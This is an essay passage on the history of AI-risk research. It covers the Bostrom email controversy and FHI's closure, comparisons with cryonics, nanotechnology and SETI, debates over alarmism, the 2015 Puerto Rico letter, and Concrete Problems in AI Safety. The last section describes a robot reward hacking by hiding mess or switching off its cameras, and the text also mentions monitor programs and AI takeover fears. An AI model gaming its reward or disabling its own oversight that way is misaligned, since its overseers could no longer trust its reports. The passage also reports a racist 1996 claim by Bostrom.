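In January 2023, Bostrom decided to publish the worst of his contributions to the Extropian list because he had heard that somebody was searching its archives for embarrassing material, and he wanted to publish first. Torres had found an email that Bostrom sent in 1996, aged 23, during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. In it, Bostrom wrote that he liked the statement that black people are more stupid than white people and thought it was true. He said this didn't mean he disliked black people, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would understand the statement.

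In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message "disgusting" and said that he had first apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He also said that it didn't represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with the email, where he wrote that he thought the statement true. He deferred to people who knew more on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. He said that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but that he favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

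After the apology, according to the Guardian's report *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, fellow academics accused Bostrom of evasion and the Centre for Effective Altruism said it "unequivocally" condemned his words. On the movement's forum, *I support Bostrom* argued that people shouldn't judge him by what he had written as a student decades earlier. A commenter who broadly agreed still thought less of him as a "grand strategist for humanity" if this was the best apology he could honestly have made. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* said the subject was so stressful for its writer that they didn't plan to take part in any long debate about it.

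Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as support for their argument about eugenics. The email shows that Bostrom made a racist claim in 1996, but not that his concern about extinction grew out of it. His defence of some kinds of genetic selection is more relevant to Torres's case, and he had published on the subject for years.

Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten". He thought the good ideas had been taken up in better places. He and Pearce had founded a new association in 1998 to make transhumanism more respectable, but anyone could still search the list's archive.

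### Why Oxford closed the institute

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

Bostrom told Ough that the university had blamed the closure on a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said it hadn't. Oxford has not contradicted him, but its public statement said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close the institute.

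The institute's difficulties began before the email surfaced. The university froze the institute's hiring in late 2020, more than two years earlier, and stopped it from raising money. The institute had outgrown the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The institute and the faculty quarrelled over paperwork, including the bill for a visitor's SIM card that somebody had forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In 2021 a senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom's management, and the letter reached the faculty. The next year, the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business embarrassed people connected with effective altruism, which he had supported.

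The email may still have made the institute harder to save. During his suspension Bostrom couldn't contact his colleagues, and staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director. Senior staff were looking for alternatives, including a move to the Faculty of Physics. The scandal may have made potential hosts more cautious, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Staff suspected that the philosophers had blocked the move, which is also unproven. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions by repeating its statement.

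The researchers had also considered leaving Oxford altogether. They stayed because they valued their association with the university, which was therefore able to close them down.

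## Cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and SETI

Other people had already tried to get subjects that sounded like science fiction taken seriously, and by the 2010s the funders of AI safety were studying how they had fared. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when Holden Karnofsky criticised it, later joined Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran. There he wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), about how young fields grow and whether donors can help. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to research on the risks of advanced AI, because Open Philanthropy was most likely to use the lessons there.

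"Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth", Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, found that fields often grow when donors pay for conferences, fellowships and professorships. But cryonics had hardly grown in fifty years, and neither had molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. In both fields, early advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. They were also rude about the nearest established science (cryobiology for cryonics, chemistry for nanotechnology), where they most needed recruits and money. The publicity and rudeness irritated the established scientists, who worked to keep the advocates out.

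Muehlhauser doubted his own explanation. He thought the fields might have stayed small simply because their main claims were questionable, and he was "very uncertain" that the quarrels had made much difference. He had studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases quickly, and some of what he knew about nanotechnology came from conversations with its early advocates. Still, his findings could be read as advice to do the technical work first and be polite to researchers in neighbouring fields. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which he didn't discuss, is a useful check on that advice because its founders largely followed it.

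### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), Robert Ettinger argued for freezing the dead so that future doctors might revive them. By 2017 companies had preserved about 250 people, in some cases only their heads. Cryobiologists study how cold affects living cells and how to prevent the damage it does. Cryonicists and cryobiologists wanted some of the same technology, and at first they got on quite well.

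The main account of how cryonicists and cryobiologists fell out is *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991), by the cryonicist Mike Darwin. He describes himself as one of the war's "generals" and warns readers about his prejudices. He quotes letters and minutes at length, but a few of his most serious charges depend on one person's word.

In July 1968 the Cryonics Society of New York had to freeze its first patient with no warning. Its secretary telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe and remembered him as friendly and full of practical advice. Rowe later became known for repeating that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow. Five cryobiologists sat on the cryonics societies' scientific council in March 1969. Darwin writes that within about a year, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on it to resign. One of them, Armand Karow, told Darwin he had been passed over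 for the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of his links with cryonics, though nobody else confirms this.

The evidence for the story about the supplier is weaker still. An anonymous manager at Minnesota Valley Engineering, which made the large vessels cryonicists used to store whole bodies, told Darwin that Harold Meryman of the Society for Cryobiology had threatened the company with a boycott. The company stopped selling to cryonicists, who then had no reliable commercial source for nearly ten years. The evidence is firmer for a letter that another cryobiologist, Maxim Persidsky, sent to California's funeral regulator in 1980. He called cryonics a "cult" and wanted its activities "brought to a halt". A cryonicist later obtained the letter under the state's freedom of information law.

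In June 1981 Darwin attended the society's annual meeting in St Louis, where a session chairman invited him to show his slides of a cryonics procedure. About fifteen people watched. A cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics told him afterwards that rumours had spread about pictures of heads being cut off, and that the society's officers had asked what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room. Darwin denies showing such pictures.

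That September Meryman, by then the society's president, circulated a draft policy. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) collects several versions from the website of the cryonics organisation Alcor. One put the chance of reviving a frozen person at zero. Another said that encouraging people to spend tens of thousands of dollars on freezing "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". Darwin threatened legal action over the accusation of fraud, and the society left it out of the statement it adopted in 1982. There the society said only that "cadaver freezing is not science" and that the practice was an act of faith.

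New bylaws accompanying the statement let the Society for Cryobiology's governors, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". In a postal ballot, 92 per cent of voters approved the bylaws and 93 per cent approved the statement, though only 46 per cent of roughly 395 members voted. The society's *Bylaws* (1995) still contained the clause. When Darwin said on Larry King's television programme in 1989 that the society had a rule against cryonicists, its vice-president, James Southard, answered that this was "not true". The most charitable reading is that he meant the rule allowed the governors to exclude cryonicists but didn't require them to.

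### Quality control or boundary-work?

The society's response to one research project best shows what it was protecting. In 1985 some cryonicists presented work on replacing dogs' blood with another fluid and cooling the animals deeply without freezing them. Darwin reports that the society's president and treasurer both defended the paper, and that its authors agreed to leave out their affiliations and the names of their funders. The board still voted ten to none, with one abstention, to keep the abstracts out of the journal. According to the minutes, publication "would be detrimental to the Society". Southard later said that reviewers had found the work unscientific, but the minutes Darwin quotes mention no fault in it.

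The following year a director, Peter Mazur, asked the society's lawyer how to keep "body-freezers" out without getting sued. He sorted them into categories, and those who believed in cryonics privately but otherwise behaved as proper cryobiologists did "not cause us much concern". He worried about members' careers, younger members leaving and the press. Mazur would thus tolerate a colleague's disreputable belief as long as nobody heard about it, which is hard to explain as quality control. His approach is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, in which a profession expels rivals who claim to belong to it.

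The cryobiologists did have a reasonable complaint, though, and Darwin states it for them. He compares cryonics with research on spinal injuries and nuclear fusion, where people took money for speculative projects without being ostracised. But a campaigner for spinal research asks people to pay for experiments, whereas cryonicists were already charging to freeze people. Several cryobiologists told them, much as a doctor would tell someone selling an untested drug, that the objection would go away if they stopped freezing people and paid for research instead.

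Some cryobiologists were also careless with the science. On Australian television in 1990, the embryo researcher Alan Trounson insisted that ice forms inside the cells of cryonics patients and destroys them. Darwin replied that this happens only when cells cool too fast. If they cool slowly, water has time to leave them and freezes outside. He could cite a review by Mazur, who had written to the lawyer, that gave the critical rate for human embryos as about 3°C a minute. Cryonics patients cool about fifty times more slowly. Darwin was right about this, but drying out also damages cells, and being right about the ice didn't bring anybody closer to reviving a patient.

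His history also complicates Muehlhauser's. Publicity did annoy the scientists. David Pegg, a leading researcher on organ preservation, complained that reporters ignored his serious work in favour of the "cadaver freezers". But Darwin says that cryonicists were mild and defensive until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only after years of attacks. If so, much of the disparagement came after the exclusion and can't have caused it. (Darwin is hardly neutral about who started it, and he calls cryobiology "drab" and "overspecialized" in the same article.)

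Lack of growth may also have helped cause the hostility, rather than result from it. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered to test how well cryonicists' methods worked, but they turned him down because they couldn't afford it. Ettinger and another early leader, Saul Kent, believed that cryobiologists would have supported them, or at least kept quiet, if cryonics had become big enough to pay for ordinary research. By their account, the movement was already too small before the bylaws changed.

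### Banked kidneys

Ice causes much of the damage when organs freeze. Vitrification avoids ice by filling the organ with protective chemicals and cooling it until the liquid turns into a kind of glass. Gregory Fahy, the society treasurer who had defended the dog paper, was among the first to argue that this should work for whole organs. Warming an organ again is harder, because ice forms if it warms too slowly and the organ cracks if it warms unevenly.

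Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Vitrification and Nanowarming of Kidneys*, avoided this by putting iron oxide nanoparticles into rat kidneys and heating the particles with radio waves, which warmed the whole organ quickly and evenly. Most of the team worked at the University of Minnesota, and Fahy was a co-author. *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* reports that rats whose own kidneys had been removed survived on transplanted rat kidneys that had been stored for up to 100 days. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* describes electrical activity returning in a part of the mouse brain important for memory.

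Pig kidneys, which are about the size of human ones, followed in October 2026. ATP-BIO's *Landmark Study Demonstrates First Successful Long-Term Cryopreservation and Nanowarming of Human-Scale Kidneys* (2026) announced that researchers had kept them at −150°C for up to a year and that they worked again after warming and transplantation. The kidneys produced urine, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Pig Kidneys Frozen for Months Rewarmed* (2026), but the team has yet to show that these organs can sustain life over the long term.

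Meryman's 1981 draft said that nobody had a confirmed case of an intact animal organ surviving cryopreservation. That is now out of date, and cryonicists can fairly say that organ banking was never a fantasy. But in the kidney experiments, researchers chose the organ, prepared it in a laboratory and planned from the start how to warm it. A cryonics patient has already died, often after a long illness, and nobody knows how to warm a whole body without destroying it. Patients frozen by older methods also have ice damage. The experiments make one necessary step more plausible but provide very little evidence about the rest.

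The society softened its position before most of these results appeared. The magazine *Cryonics* (2018) compared the society's old bylaws with a version announced that January and found that the wording about freezing the dead was gone, though the governors could still exclude anyone who misrepresented cryobiology. In September 2018 the society issued a new statement, which Darwin's article now reproduces. It still says that nobody knows how to revive a whole mammal, and that storing the dead is "not science". But it calls the practice "speculation or hope", whereas the old one called it faith, and treats it as outside the society's business. Darwin predicted in 1991 that success with organs would make cryobiologists more aggressive, but so far it hasn't.

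Journals have also become a little more accepting of cryonics affiliations. The dog researchers of 1985 couldn't publish in their own society's journal, even after offering to hide their affiliation. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American doctors about whether preservation might keep enough of the brain's information for revival. One author gave his affiliation as the European Biostasis Foundation.

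### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed machines called assemblers that would position reactive molecules precisely and so build almost anything that physics allows. The historian Patrick McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, calls people like him "visioneers". They had technical training and made detailed designs, but their money came mostly from entrepreneurs, private foundations and curious citizens rather than universities' usual funders. As outsiders, they avoided peer review but lacked the legitimacy that federal money brings. The groups overlapped a good deal. Keith Henson, who co-founded a society to promote space colonies, was also the Alcor member who obtained Persidsky's letter.

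Drexler fits Muehlhauser's pattern only roughly. He published a short technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981. His popular book, *Engines of Creation*, came out in 1986, and the full technical treatment, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. So he did some science first, but most readers, including most chemists, encountered the popular version before there was a detailed one to check.

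Drexler's popular account of nanotechnology included the "grey goo" scenario, in which a machine could copy itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of materials. Drexler meant this as a warning about one careless design in a mostly hopeful book, but it was the part people remembered. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* and suggested abandoning some lines of research.

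That was awkward for chemists and materials scientists, who had begun using the word "nanotechnology" for their own work on very small structures. President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and it started with the new budget year that autumn. Muehlhauser credits George W. Bush with creating it in 2003, but the act Bush signed on 3 December 2003 gave the existing programme a basis in law.

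Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was the initiative's best-known scientific supporter and Drexler's best-known critic. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells put molecules together precisely without them.

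*Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the act. Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked how it could work without water, and how a machine that needed water could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would press reactive molecules together mechanically, without enzymes or water. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react the way you want. He then left the chemistry aside, told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children," and asked other chemists to help him reassure them.

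Smalley's chemical objections were serious, and Drexler hadn't built anything he could use to answer them. The remark about children has no bearing on whether assemblers would work, but it helps explain why supporters of a large public programme wanted to keep Drexler at a distance. A public that associated nanotechnology with grey goo might not want to pay for it, which gave them a reason to exclude him but doesn't make them wrong about the chemistry.

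The initiative's money went to chemistry, materials and electronics. The 2003 act called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used, and Drexler's supporters saw this as a way of avoiding his proposal. A National Research Council committee did consider his ideas in its 2006 report. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately the machines he proposed would work, and it recommended funding experiments to try to find out. The committee was much more open to his ideas than Smalley had been, but no large programme followed.

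Drexler tried to take back his warning about "grey goo" eighteen years after the phrase entered circulation. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular factories wouldn't need any machine that could copy itself and run loose, so such an accident was easy to avoid. They worried more about people deliberately building weapons. Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, where his colleagues already accepted that a technology could matter before it existed.

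### SETI

SETI began inside ordinary science. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison calculated in *Nature* that radio telescopes could pick up signals if anyone was sending them from nearby stars, and suggested a frequency to try. The next year Frank Drake used a telescope in West Virginia to listen for signals from two stars. Later searchers used the same instruments as other radio astronomers and often worked alongside them.

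SETI researchers still faced ridicule. In February 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA his Golden Fleece Award, a prize for wasting public money, for planning to spend $14 million to $15 million on SETI over seven years. In 1981 he got Congress to remove the programme's funding for the following year. The astronomer Carl Sagan met Proxmire and persuaded him to drop his opposition. Sagan also collected signatures from dozens of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, for a petition in *Science*. Congress later restored the funding.

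NASA began observing on 12 October 1992, after giving its SETI programme a duller name, the High Resolution Microwave Survey. Congress cancelled it within a year. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada, who led the effort to cancel it, said that "not a single flying saucer has applied for FAA approval". The survey's budget was $12.3 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of NASA's.

Stephen Garber, a NASA historian, examined Congress's decision to cancel NASA's SETI programme in *Searching for Good Science* (1999). He found that nearly everyone who knew the programme thought it was valid science. He attributes the cancellation to Congress's desperation to cut the deficit, bad timing, the programme's association with flying saucers, and a lack of support from other scientists and big aerospace contractors. Although Garber worked for NASA, his explanation is persuasive, because cancelling the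 programme could do almost nothing to reduce the deficit and a programme with more supporters would probably have survived.

SETI researchers had tried hard to avoid being associated with flying saucers. Sagan and Drake both rejected claims that aliens had visited the Earth. In 1989 researchers agreed on principles under which anyone who found a possible signal would have others check it before announcing it. UFO enthusiasts mostly offered eyewitness stories, so the astronomers could truthfully say they worked to a different standard. This distinction was sound, but Bryan's joke was still effective.

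Private donors then took over the funding. The SETI Institute in California continued the search of nearby stars with money from technology founders including William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore and Paul Allen. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years for the Breakthrough Listen project, and Martin Rees was among the scientists who appeared at the launch.

Money didn't give SETI a secure place in astronomy. In *SETI Is Part of Astrobiology* (2018), Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State, criticized NASA's 2015 strategy for astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. The strategy said that traditional SETI was not part of astrobiology and was well funded by private sources. Wright thought both statements were wrong. He argued that a field that looks for microbes on other planets has no principled reason to exclude technological life, and that most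 SETI researchers had very little money. Students couldn't build careers in a subject without grants, so few entered it, and the shortage of people then made it look marginal. NASA officials excluded SETI from astrobiology without claiming that it was bad science.

NASA has since returned to SETI under another name, the search for "technosignatures", which are detectable signs of technology such as industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere. It held a workshop on them in 2018, and in 2020 it gave a grant to a team that included Wright to work out what such pollution would look like through a telescope. These steps are modest compared with the survey Congress cancelled. In 2022 NASA also set up a panel to consider how to study UFOs, and the official in charge said that the agency wasn't shying away from the reputational risk. The panel found no evidence that any sighting had an extraterrestrial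 origin.

### What the comparison can bear

| | Cryonics | Molecular nanotechnology | SETI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical output | Little before the popular campaign; later progress on organs, not whole bodies | A short paper, then a popular book, then a technical one; no working assembler | Calculations and telescope searches from the start; no confirmed signal |
| Nearest science | Cryobiologists excluded advocates | Leading chemists rejected the central idea and kept the name | Many astronomers approved; NASA's astrobiology programme kept it apart for years |
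| Money | Customers and private donors | Private donors; public money went to other kinds of nanotechnology | NASA until 1993, then mostly private donors |
| Could anyone test the core claim? | Preservation, yes; revival of today's patients, not yet | Parts of it, by experiment | A signal would confirm it; silence can't refute it |

Of the three fields, SETI gained the most scientific respect, and its founders were the ones who behaved as Muehlhauser's findings would recommend. It still lost its public funding, so treating neighbouring fields well can't have been enough. The reason seems to be that scientific respect and political support come from different people. Sagan persuaded Senator Proxmire in person to drop his opposition in the early 1980s, but astronomers' approval didn't stop Senator Bryan from ending the funding.

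The row on testing doesn't fit Popper's falsifiability criterion neatly. SETI can't show that the galaxy is empty, however long it goes without finding a signal. Wright and two colleagues estimated in 2018 that all radio searches had covered about as much of the possible search space as a large hot tub holds of the Earth's oceans. Yet a SETI researcher can book a telescope, search a particular star at particular frequencies and publish the result, even if they find nothing. This may matter more to colleagues than whether anyone could disprove the whole idea, because it gives them something to check. Cryonicists can now run and publish similarly specific tests on kidneys. In 2012 superintelligence researchers could do very little testing of this kind. They also had private funding, few technical results and sceptics in a neighbouring science, so their position was closer to that of Drexler's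 molecular nanotechnology than to that of Drake's SETI.

Two other cases suggest that the advice to start with technical work is less reliable than it looks. The physicist Gerard O'Neill spent years on calculations for space colonies before he published his popular book, *The High Frontier*. McCray describes him testifying to Congress, working on a study at a NASA research centre and carefully keeping his distance from Timothy Leary, the psychedelic drug advocate, who had taken up the idea. O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, but nobody built one. Bioethicists, by contrast, began as outsiders to medicine, many of them theologians, and annoyed a lot of doctors. Muehlhauser thinks they succeeded largely because doctors had neglected the ethics of their own work. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical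 ethics, but 84 per cent of medical schools did by 1984.

Three fields are too few to establish a rule. The table has four rows, so even with only two possible answers per row there would be sixteen combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. Muehlhauser also grouped cryonics and nanotechnology together because both had grown slowly, then looked for what else they had in common, and any two small fields will share something. To find out whether early publicity does harm, he would have needed fields that sought publicity early and flourished, as well as fields that avoided it and disappeared, though fields of the second kind leave few histories. Comparing how advocates behaved also can't rule out an explanation that Muehlhauser himself mentioned. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built an assembler, and scientists who expected that result would have avoided both subjects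 however politely the advocates had behaved.

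## Separating the field from alarmism

Alarmism means warning more strongly than the evidence supports. A warning can be terrifying without being alarmist, if the danger really is that large. Suppose a researcher studies the evidence and concludes that advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The researcher could report this in several ways:

- Accurate: "There is about one chance in twenty that this will kill everyone."
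- Inflated: "This will kill everyone unless we stop it."
- Muted: "This technology has potential pitfalls that deserve research."

A 5 per cent chance of extinction is frightening without exaggeration, since with eight billion people alive it means 400 million deaths on average. A muted description of that risk can be true, but most people who heard it would guess that the odds were far below 5 per cent. Understating a danger in this way is called reticence, a bias that researchers have tried to measure among climate scientists.

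People in a dispute about risk seldom agree on the probability. If a researcher believes the chance is 5 per cent and says so, a colleague who puts it at one in 100,000 will hear a 5,000-fold exaggeration. If the colleague is right, the researcher has made a bad estimate but reported it honestly, which is a different fault from believing 5 per cent and talking as if it were 90.

### Why AI researchers feared hype

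AI researchers had already suffered from exaggeration within their own field. In 1955 the field's founders proposed that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. Programs that did well in the laboratory then proved useless in everyday situations, and the field went through several "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed. Khatchadourian quotes Bostrom as saying that "AI" became "an unwanted epithet" among academics and their funders. Researchers retreated to narrower problems such as vision and speech, and many came to distrust grand predictions, whether hopeful or fearful.

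In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He had known I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and had watched people outside the field study Good's paper like a Bible. Horvitz co-chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Margaret Boden, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, but none of the futurists whose ideas the panel would assess.

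The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists who felt an urgent need to act had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), said that AI was in a very different position and that its researchers found progress somewhat disappointing. Most of the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems, such as privacy and malicious software that could reason about its victims.

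This advice went further than the panel's evidence. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the chairs expected technical work to show how likely one was. If nobody had yet defined the event properly, it was too early to reassure the public about it. The interim report contains no figures, and David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term questions, told Khatchadourian that he wasn't comfortable claiming to be "ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years".

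Horvitz and Selman also did boundary-work. They named Ray Kurzweil as the leading utopian but traced fears of catastrophe to "popular novels and movies". Bostrom and Yudkowsky had by then been publishing arguments about the danger for years. Still, the panel recommended research on checking how complex systems behave, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have welcomed.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. When a reporter asked him in early 2015 about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He said people might be dying of pollution there in hundreds of years, and it would sound heartless not to care, but nobody could do anything useful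 about it yet. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs.

The comparison soon appeared without most of this reasoning. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that by March 2016 Ng was simply telling a conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

Ng's argument depends on the danger being very distant, and many of his colleagues disagreed that it was. When Bostrom polled AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Khatchadourian calls such polls unscientific, but Ng had no better evidence for "hundreds of years". Moreover, overpopulation builds up slowly and visibly, whereas Bostrom feared that AI might improve gradually for decades and then pass from the level of a "village idiot" to that of a genius with hardly any warning. In that case,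 waiting until the problem was visible would mean acting too late.

Ng had a stronger point when he said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. In early 2015, few people who warned about superintelligence could have proposed an experiment for an engineer at Baidu to run.

### Three days in Puerto Rico

Risk researchers responded to the charge of alarmism partly by associating with leading AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had started the year before, brought the two groups together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the meeting. The organising committee, listed in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included Stuart Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig, both chairs of the AAAI panel, and the three founders of DeepMind, the British AI company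 that Google had recently bought.

About 70 researchers attended the meeting, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Huw Price were there, as were economists, lawyers and Musk. The organisers invited no journalists and didn't announce the meeting until it was over. They also promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission, which let people speculate without having their remarks reported the next day.

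The most contentious subject came late in the programme. On the first day the participants heard about law, economics and the future of AI, and had a long afternoon break to talk on the beach. The next morning they debated when machines might reach human level, but the organisers asked them to save questions about what would happen next until four o'clock. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge among the panellists. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that people were ready to listen to each other by the time the session began.

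In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, Selman explained why many AI researchers had changed their minds since 2009, when the panel thought the warnings from outside AI were "too alarmist". Machines had started to see and hear after fifty years of attempts, deep learning had succeeded after many experts had given up on neural networks, and companies were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale. All his reasons concerned progress in AI. The risk researchers' new manner may have helped, but AI researchers would probably have taken the subject more seriously anyway.

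Selman found no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically, but AI researchers couldn't easily restrict techniques such as face recognition that had many ordinary uses. He suggested building safeguards into AI systems, for example by proving limits on their behaviour or having a separate program monitor the main one.

### The letter and the headlines

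The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* on 11 January 2015. The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They hoped AI might help end disease and poverty, and wanted to gain its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" don't appear in the letter. Ten years later, the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

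An attached document set out the research priorities, which CSER summarised as work in law, ethics, economics and computer science. They included legal and ethical questions about autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed their inclusion in its article *Artificial intelligence research call*. The document also had a section on superintelligence. Someone who cared only about jobs or only about extinction could therefore find a reason to sign.

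More than 8,000 people did. They included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading figures in deep learning, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their statements elsewhere show how little the letter tells us about what each of them believed:

- Musk had written on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".
- Hawking had warned a month earlier that AI could end humanity, according to ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*.
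- Four signatories, whose article the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes, imagined aliens announcing that they would arrive in a few decades and humanity replying, "OK, call us when you get here".
- Hinton told Khatchadourian later that year that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.
- Etzioni had dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex".
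- Selman told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

The letter stated Selman's views accurately but understated those of Bostrom, who had compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Bostrom's signature wasn't dishonest, since the letter asked for research without giving odds of disaster, and his views were available in his best-selling book. But, as with the Cambridge centre's advisers, readers who saw only the famous names couldn't tell who feared extinction and who was worried about problems such as faulty mortgage software.

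People on each side saw the event as a success for their own view. Selman said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria about superintelligence and draw attention to nearer problems. On LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI* described the meeting as a welcome sign of "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

Press coverage was sensational despite the letter's mild wording. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might enslave us. Such coverage alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, who had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. The writer at Popular Science was furious and accused journalists of lying.

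Four days after the letter came out, Musk announced that he was giving the institute $10 million for research grants. He said he could imagine outcomes from which human civilisation would never recover. Popular Science updated its article to admit that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. CNET's headline had misrepresented the letter, but it reasonably described what Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, wanted.

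Musk's money changed academics' behaviour more clearly than the letter did. They applied for the grants instead of ridiculing them, and Bostrom's institute helped assess the proposals. One grant from the 2015 programme supported Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, who helped write the field's next attempt to avoid alarmism.

### Accidents without extreme scenarios

Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, was working at Google when he read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He found their work thought-provoking, but wanted to study the kinds of system that people were already building. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used a plainer term for the danger, "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They thought researchers could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence,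 and that invoking it led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** its designers reward it only for moving a box, so it knocks over a vase that is in the way.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or switches off its own cameras.
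- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask about every object it finds, so it has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones aren't.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

In the cases of the vase and the hidden mess, the designers have given the robot the wrong goal. Bostrom's 2002 machine, which turned the solar system into a calculator, had the same fault. The robot examples differ from his largely in scale and vocabulary. In an interview introduced by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei said that if an AI more powerful than humans had problems like these, the result could be the kind of disaster Bostrom described.

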